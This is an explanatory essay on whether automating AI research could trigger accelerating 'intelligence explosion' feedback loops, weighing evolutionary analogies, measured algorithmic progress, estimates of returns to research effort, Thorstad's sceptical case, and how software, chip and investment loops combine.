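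If no number of weaker researchers can replace a better one, no value of R in the research equation can represent the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood. They suggest directly measuring how much a more capable model speeds up research, which may be possible without knowing why.

A new ability can also reduce the number of copies a developer can run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the move to models that reason at length before answering was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models need substantially more compute to run, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them, although each is a better researcher.

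### Why human brains grew

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence that better designs keep producing gains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he argued that most of the difference between the species must lie in how the brains work. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

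The growth in hominid brain size still suggests that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other organs, but hominid brains grew. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. By analogy, a better AI design could make additional chips more valuable.

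Yudkowsky also saw no sign that improvements had become much harder to find. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. These intervals prove little by themselves, because nobody can measure how much intelligence each step added. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could have shortened the second interval even if improvements were getting harder to find.

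His reply uses population genetics. A mutation that gives its bearers a fitness advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 percent and the spread would take 87,500 generations. At twenty years per generation, that is about 1.7 million years, nearly all the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. So the benefit of each improvement can't have shrunk very far, or evolution would almost have stopped.

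However, this argument measures benefits in surviving offspring, not in intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that small differences in intelligence could have led to many more offspring if, for example, people preferred the cleverest mates.

Yudkowsky then imagined the same difficulty curve with the minds themselves doing the searching, so that the search speeds up as they become more intelligent. If its speed is proportional to their intelligence, the mathematics matches Moravec's model of knowledge and computing power. Growth is exponential if intelligence rises in proportion to the accumulated search effort, and singular if it rises with the square of that effort. He read the fossil record as showing a linear or somewhat steeper rise, but admitted that stronger selection could explain all of the extra steepness. Taken at face value, the record puts the loop near the boundary between exponential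 growth and self-sustaining acceleration. It isn't enough to tell which side the loop is on, especially as the comparison uses brain size and stone tools rather than a real unit of intelligence.

### Can the jump from chimpanzee to human happen again?

Better brains may be only part of the reason humans can land on the Moon and chimpanzees can't. There are also far more humans, and language lets them accumulate knowledge. Going from sharing no knowledge to sharing a little might help far more than going from a little to a lot. If so, humans have already had most of the benefit, and an AI system with a better design than ours would not gain an advantage over us like the one we have over chimpanzees.

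Yudkowsky answered that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that the question is whether other large gains remain. The printing press brought great benefits long after speech and writing, and people still can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or rewrite how their own minds work. He found it hard to believe that such a young species had already passed every important threshold. This is a judgement of plausibility, and he acknowledged that growth records can do little to confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain.

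Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, raises a more basic objection to using evolution as evidence. He argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things may have gone unused. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano infers that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. He expects AI to improve more steadily because engineers aim at usefulness from the start.

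This weakens the evidence from brains. The hominid record may show what happens at the start of a search on a neglected problem, when the easy improvements are still there, whereas AI developers have been looking for such improvements since the field began.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also rejects the analogy between human evolution and a sudden rise in AI capabilities. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so humans gained enormously once they could pass on learning through culture. AI developers can already pass on data, code and trained models from one generation of systems to the next.

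Yudkowsky thought engineers should find each step easier than evolution did, because they can plan. Evolution has rarely produced freely rotating wheels, since half a wheel is little use to an animal. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. But he acknowledged that difficulty could change from one step to the next in a different way for engineers than for evolution. An unplanned search reached human intelligence without exponentially larger brains, but we can't infer from this how fast engineers or AI systems will improve on that.

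### What past software progress consisted of

The history of AI provides more direct evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms had made language models about 20,000 times as efficient to train over roughly a decade. It attributed a sevenfold gain, or about 20 percent of the doublings in efficiency, to the transformer, a 2017 network design that can process all the words of a passage at once during training. The transformer replaced designs such as the LSTM, which reads words one after another.

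To find where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Improvements partly overlap, so multiplying their reported gains overstates progress.

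The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 30 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. The researchers extended the trends to the computing budgets of 2023, with these results:

| Change in design or training | Estimated efficiency gain | Share of progress, in doublings |
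|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The better balance refers to a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should increase training data in step with model size. The earlier advice was to put more of any extra computing into larger models.

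Both of the largest gains depend on scale. The transformer was a single invention, but its benefit grew each year as developers trained larger models. Part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from buying more chips. At a training budget of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have given over the same period.

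The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these transformers grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

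AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not gain any more from the transformer by training at larger scale, so they would have to find something new. Research effort alone would then achieve less than past progress suggests.

But the 352-fold figure is extrapolated from LSTM runs more than 100,000 times smaller than the 2023 budget. The reconstructed total is also only about a sixth of the earlier estimate, and the team did not run experiments on data. Citing earlier work, Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this for the changes they tested, but small gains from other changes could still add up to the shortfall from the earlier estimate.

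### Better data instead of better algorithms

Better data could explain much of the missing progress. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that it accounts for most software progress, though this is the author's view and not the organisation's. The author credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best case for this.

The author's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that gap, but their training data differs a great deal. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to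 do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data.

A stronger model is one source of better data. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. However, the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, and imitating an existing model doesn't by itself take AI beyond the best model available. Distillation therefore helps the loop mainly by reducing the compute each digital researcher needs, so that more of them can run.

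The author isn't sure that better data can explain how fast models have improved. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and artificial data still find very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. But models improved in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

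The strength of the feedback loop depends on where past gains came from. If they came mostly from scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips will struggle to match them. If they came from data, AI systems might keep improving their successors by writing better examples and practice tasks. After weighing both possibilities, the author came to see a software-driven explosion as less likely, but still possible.

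### Where AI already improves AI

AI systems already improve some parts of other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues mention programs that search for better network layouts, tune the settings of training runs and help design chips. They also describe how AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own play. Its basic design stayed the same, and the improvement came from the data it generated.

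AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs by having a language model propose changes, scoring the results with automatic tests, and building on the best versions. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a complete feedback loop, though a weak one. Judging by these figures, the routine took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent.

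More recent work has also automated parts of the supply of training material. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, training on artificial tasks and highly curated data has started to use as much computing as general pretraining, or more. It is harder to say how much of the resulting improvement is due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues say that the share of technical advances produced by AI is one of the most useful figures companies could publish.

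### Why a spurt can end

AlphaEvolve's small effect on total training time is an example of a more general limit. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the processes and their computing costs add up, then overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If each process uses half the computing at first, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of two, however much AI improves its half.

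| Gain in the process AI improves | Computing still needed | Total gain | Effect on the total of a further 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 + 50 = 100 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 50 + 25 = 75 | 1.33-fold | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 50 + 5 = 55 | 1.82-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50 + 0.5 = 50.5 | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 50 | 2-fold | 0 |

The last column shows why acceleration would stop. The loop's strength depends partly on how much a gain in one process improves the whole system, and that effect shrinks as the process uses less of the computing. The loop could therefore fall back below the threshold while AI was still making rapid progress on its half of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

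A spurt can also end because a process approaches its natural maximum. One example is the efficiency of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 percent of the maximum, research can at most double their efficiency. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency already doubles about every six months, so a spurt that could only double efficiency would bring forward only about half a year of ordinary progress.

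Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as testing whether a program runs faster. Checking a new architecture takes more, partly because an idea may show its value only at large scale. Yet in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, a new architecture produced most of the gains. AI may therefore at first help most with the kinds of improvement that have contributed least.

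Such a spurt might also have little effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which systems rapidly get better at optimising algorithms but not at the wider range of work in the economy.

The factor of two is a limit only while both processes remain necessary. If AI learns to improve the slow process too, the spurt can resume. A new design might even remove that process, as the transformer removed the need to read training text one word at a time.

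## Do better minds outrun the growing difficulty of improving them?

Improving the design of a mind probably gets harder once researchers have found the easy improvements, as it does in most fields economists have measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady pace only because the industry kept adding researchers.

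To compare fields, Bloom and colleagues divide a field's percentage growth by its research effort and call the result research productivity. In the 2017 working-paper version, they report that it fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips, about 5 percent for crop yields and 3.5 percent for new drugs. For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The only exception in their summary is one calculation for cotton, and a second calculation for cotton shows a decline. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable consensus that constant research effort does not bring constant progress.

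AI could supply the extra researchers, but their number would have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Bloom and colleagues' figures for β, which measures that growing difficulty, show how much this depends on the field. Bloom and colleagues assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), so the returns to research effort, r, equal 1/β.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r if λ is 1 |
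|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms' sales, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, soybeans and wheat, 1969–2009 | 3.3–9.9% | 3.7–7.2 | 0.14–0.27 |

Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they have the lowest β in the table. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so roughly five doublings of the transistor count accompanied each doubling of effort. Research productivity fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify paying for the extra researchers.

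A workforce that doubles with every doubling of efficiency would be far more than enough to keep progress accelerating if AI research is like chip research, but it would fall behind the growing difficulty almost at once if AI research is like plant breeding. The chip figure is somewhat optimistic, though. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in dollars, which also pay for equipment, and that r would be lower if only the number of researchers grew.

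### When AI does all the research

In an example from Forethought, AI researchers raise their own efficiency by writing papers. At first the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. How long each later doubling takes depends on how many papers it needs.

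| Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 1, 2, 4, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 1, 2, 4, … | 2, 2, 2, … | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 1, 2, 4, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Progress still accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

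The example leaves out duplicated work. In the research equation, doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2^λ, while the next doubling becomes 2^β times as hard, so:

length of the next doubling = length of the last × 2^(β − λ)

Doublings get shorter when r, or λ/β, is greater than 1, so the size of β alone settles nothing.

### Estimates from human research

We can estimate r before research is automated, because it also applies to research by people. In that case, r is the number of times efficiency has doubled for each doubling of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the ways to calculate it. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both have been growing exponentially for long enough.

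Forethought estimates r for computer algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient per year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Forethought puts little trust in this number, since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

More careful statistical methods need a long series of measurements, and for most of AI there is only a single average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist. They compared gains in training efficiency with the number of papers published in three fields. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language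 models the highest. The 90 percent intervals are wide:

- 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision
- 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error
- 1.07 to 3.21 for language models

Forethought reports earlier estimates by Epoch AI. The central value was 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. Outside machine learning, it was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Most of these values are above 1, but several are close enough to 1 that a modest error could change the answer.

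Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers, by counting both staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 as research inputs. Spending on computing power doubled about 1.9 times a year and staff about 1.2 times. Weighting computing power at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives 1.7 doublings of research effort a year. The training efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times a year, so r is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. The paper-based estimate for language models is higher, and its whole 90 percent interval lies above 1.

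The disagreement is not surprising given how little the data can show. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than a model in which effort makes no difference (λ = 0). They report that often no available measure passes this test. Many explanations fit a steady upward trend, so these failures don't mean that research is useless.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months or 31

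Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. They average the central values for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency today. The rest follows from the formula for doubling times:

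- λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast.
- Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the last: 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on.
- Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
- The first nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The model reaches infinity only two months later, so it can't stay accurate for long after this prediction. Its starting point is cautious, however, because it gives the new AI workforce no head start over today's human researchers.

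The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ, and 1.40 is hard to believe because duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists economists' earlier estimates of this exponent, which range from 0.10 to 0.85. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that also found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data.

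They hope their estimate of the ratio of λ to β is still about right. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives λ/β but not λ or β separately. Halving both λ and β would fit the same history equally well but predict a different future, because the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference, λ − β, determines how quickly.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
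|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | About 370-fold | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 87% | 100,000-fold | 31 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 93% | 10-billion-fold | 5 years |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 107% | Never reached | Never |

With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is practically unchanged, but reaching a tenfold pace takes 31 months instead of 17 and requires a 100,000-fold efficiency gain instead of a 370-fold one. A 370-fold gain is within the range of past experience, but a 100,000-fold gain on a fixed stock of chips leaves far more room for researchers to hit some limit first. All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so they would double if it took nine months instead of 4.5.

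### Errors that raise or lower r

The published estimates may be too low because of how they count researchers. Ho and Whitfill used papers on natural language processing and deep learning as a stand-in for research on language models, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. But language models also benefit from work in other fields. For example, they use residual connections, which let information skip past parts of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research.

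Missing some of the researchers doesn't matter if their number grows at the same rate as the rest, because r depends only on growth rates. But Erdil and colleagues note that a new field often grows much faster than the wider field around it, because it starts from a small base. Suppose efficiency doubles three times while the number of specialists doubles twice. Counting only specialists gives an r of 1.5. If the research that mattered came from a wider community that doubled only once, r is 3. Ho and Whitfill expect a similar error in their OpenAI estimate, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the company. They also give a possible counterargument, that outside ideas may be less useful because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models.

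Growing computing power makes the estimates of r too high, because those based only on counts of people or papers include progress that faster-growing computing power helped to produce. In the OpenAI figures, 1.6 doublings of efficiency for 1.2 doublings of staff would give an r of 1.3 if staff were the only input, but counting computing power as well lowers it to 0.96. Past gains that depended on growing scale, like much of the transformer's, also raise the estimates. Under Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption about how researchers and experimental compute combine, holding that compute fixed would divide all their estimates of r by three, putting every one below 1.

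It is less clear whether the measure of progress makes the estimates too high or too low. The feedback loop depends on how much research the AI systems can do, while the estimates use training efficiency. The calculation assumes that halving the computing needed for training is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. It may be worth more, if no number of weaker researchers can replace a better one. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an r based on intelligence could be lower. Most estimates are also too low because they leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools.

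Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the size of these corrections. It starts from the earlier figure for computer vision and adjusts it step by step.

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, not just more numerous | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
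| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The upward corrections nearly triple r and the downward ones cut the result by 70 percent, so the final 1.2 depends on large guesses that mostly cancel out. The first correction alone could decide whether r ends up above 1. Forethought doubles r because small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying it by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a final r of about 1.0.

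Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial boost from automation at about 60 percent. Its earlier report suggested 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with hardware held constant. These ranges describe the evidence better than any single value. Acceleration is a serious possibility, but nobody has measured r well enough to treat acceleration as the expected result.

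### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad thinks sceptics need not accept such an even-handed verdict, because sustained accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and its defenders must provide unusually strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and those left are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. This happened because earlier researchers had already found the easier drugs, not because later researchers were lazier or less well educated.

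Replacing human researchers with AI systems would not make the remaining ideas easier to find, because the growing difficulty comes from the problem itself. Human research slows down partly because people must master large bodies of knowledge, and Thorstad grants that machines would be better at this. But even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

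The research equation is consistent with most of this. It applies the same β to people and machines, and any β above 0 means that each improvement makes the next one harder. But when the researchers are AIs, gains in efficiency also enlarge the workforce. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips, and no duplication of work, twenty doublings of efficiency would make the next percentage gain 16 times as hard while multiplying the number of AI researchers by about a million. With the β of 3.4 for the US economy, difficulty would grow much faster than the workforce. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity as a prime example of diminishing returns, but it is also the example in which a workforce that grew with its own output would most clearly have kept ahead of the rising difficulty. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion by themselves.

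Thorstad's case is stronger on how long favourable returns can last. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in the machines they could design. Thorstad replies that this comparison looks at a single moment near the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The same worry applies to estimates of r from young fields such as language modelling. Fast growth has misled forecasters before. A 1960 model extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and demographers now expect the population to level off.

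Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, because no program running on a pocket calculator can match a top scientist. But it sees no reason to think the limit lies just above human ability, since people were only the first animals clever enough to do science, and they differ widely in ability. In its later report, Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after full automation before progress ends, and assumes that r falls steadily along the way. The guess includes possible gains from better data, learning rules and coordination, and Forethought calls it a massive remaining uncertainty. If the true limit were much closer, Thorstad would be right about the outcome even if r started well above 1.

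Thorstad also doubts that better machinery makes minds proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. These comparisons depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponentially better odds of winning. The objection is also weaker against a loop that only adds researchers than against the claim that better training yields proportionally better ones.

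The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. Thorstad argues against expecting a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60 percent that software gains alone will fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. It gives only about a 20 percent chance to ten years of progress in one year, and expects thirty only if there is a fundamentally new approach to AI. One could accept Thorstad's conclusion and still expect the three-year jump that Forethought considers probable.

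Software can improve rapidly for a year even if diminishing returns slow progress from the start. Forethought works out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Within ten months, the software is about thirty times as good as it was.

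## Do the hardware, software and investment loops reinforce one another?

Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, it could be part of a larger process that is self-sustaining. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, mostly describe what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. But AI researchers could also design better chips, those chips would run more AI researchers, and customers who pay for AI would finance more chips and more researchers.

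### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the technical side of AI development into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the tools added to a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and do all the related work, from mining raw materials to running the plants.

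| Loop | What feeds back into AI | Main delay today | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | More capability from each calculation | About 3 months to train a leading model, less to improve a finished one | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | More calculations from each joule of energy | Many months to refit factories and make the chips | 6 orders of magnitude |
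| Chip production | More chips, and more energy to run them | Years to build new factories | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, 14 with all the sun's energy |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 12 of them make a factor of a trillion. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gets the software figure by comparing AI with people. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 operations in the brain. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 operations to train, so learning as efficiently as a person would save five orders of magnitude. The paper adds another four to ten because people spend little of their time on focused study and their brains are limited by biology. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

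The chip figure comes from Landauer's limit, a law of physics under which one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. If each operation erases ten bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold gain, but the current type of chip could improve only about 200-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow larger gains.

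Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these increases would leave room for chip production to grow about 300,000-fold.

The gains from all three loops multiply, so together they have room to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth. The energy estimate is fairly solid because astronomers know how much energy the sun emits, but the software estimate is much more speculative. All these figures are upper limits, and Forethought accepts that diminishing returns or regulation could stop progress long before AI reaches them.

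### Money that buys more chips

Better AI also brings in more revenue, which buys chips and data that make the next AI better. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this economic loop can run through a whole country's output or a single company's revenue. A company can therefore speed up its own progress without visibly changing the wider economy, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

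Much of this loop is common to any profitable technology. Its makers can spend their revenue on more factories and research, and larger production often lowers their costs. Such loops usually weaken once customers have enough of the product. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of electric light, which was a great advance, but people with well-lit homes don't keep buying more lamps. Labour is another limit, because investors can double the number of factories but not the number of workers, so output less than doubles.

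An AI company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one, whereas a second lamp factory only makes more of the same lamps. 80,000 Hours therefore expects the AI company's revenue to more than double. In its figures, computing power at leading AI companies grew three- to fourfold a year and revenue four- to fivefold, or about 1.2 doublings of revenue for each doubling of computing power. This ratio overstates the effect of the chips, because software was also improving and many customers were only just discovering the product.

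The labour limit would also disappear if AI and robots could do all the work of building and running factories, because investors could then buy more workers too. No ordinary product can replace all of that labour, and AI can't yet.

### How weak loops combine

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) combines the loops by adding their values of r. The values can be added because the size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Suppose that each doubling of research effort eventually yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Neither alone would double the workforce again, but together they yield 1.1 doublings, so progress accelerates.

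Their estimate of r for chip technology starts from a historical value of about 5, based on all the inputs to hardware research. They then adjust it:

- Thinking makes up perhaps 60 percent of the inputs, which lowers r to 3.
- Better chips also allow companies to train more capable researchers, which raises it to about 6.
- Researchers have already found the easier improvements, which lowers it to about 4.
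- Current chip technology may be close to its limits, which lowers it by some further amount.

These are rough guesses, but r would have to fall a long way to drop below 1. Even so, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the chip technology loop only about a 65 percent chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 50 percent for software (Forethought later estimated about 60 percent) and 80 percent for chip production. They put the chance at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and 90 percent for all three. All these figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

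If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would already be 83 percent for the first pair and 97 percent for all three. The lower figures make sense because the loops would tend to fail together. If extra computing power stopped producing extra intelligence, both hardware loops would weaken. If extra intelligence stopped helping research, the software loop would weaken too.

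Simple addition assumes that better software and better chips help every kind of research equally. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give a more general condition for a network of research fields that help one another. It requires a table, or matrix, showing how much the yearly gain in each stock rises when any one of the stocks grows by 1 percent. The stocks might be software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips. Here is an invented example with only two:

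| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software rises by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Yearly gain in chips rises by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

(With β at 1 in the research equation, the 0.8s are the loop strengths, k, of the two loops.)

If only software improves, each 1 percent improvement raises its yearly gain by 0.8 percent. The gain grows more slowly than the level of software, so the percentage growth rate falls. The same happens if only chips improve. But if both improve by 1 percent, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1 percent, with 0.8 from its own improvement and 0.3 from the other's, and the growth rate rises.

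The 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies a mixture without changing its proportions. Here the mixture is equal parts software and chips, but in a lopsided system it might be three parts to one. Acceleration sustains itself when the largest eigenvalue is above 1, because all the stocks can then grow together and their yearly gains will grow even faster.

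| Improvement since the start | Growth rate if only one stock improves (start = 100) | Growth rate if both improve equally (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 63 | 126 |
| 1,000-fold | 25 | 200 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6 | 398 |

Hardware and software must each help the other for growth to continue. If better chips helped software research but better software did nothing for chips, the eigenvalue would stay at 0.8 and growth would fade. However, the two effects need not be equal. In this example, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 whenever the product of the cross-effects is above 0.04, so an effect of 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in the other is enough.

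This helps explain the high odds for chip production. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, the loop's own entry in the matrix is already 1. Even small cross-effects with software or chip technology would then push the eigenvalue above 1, unless scarce raw materials lowered the entry.

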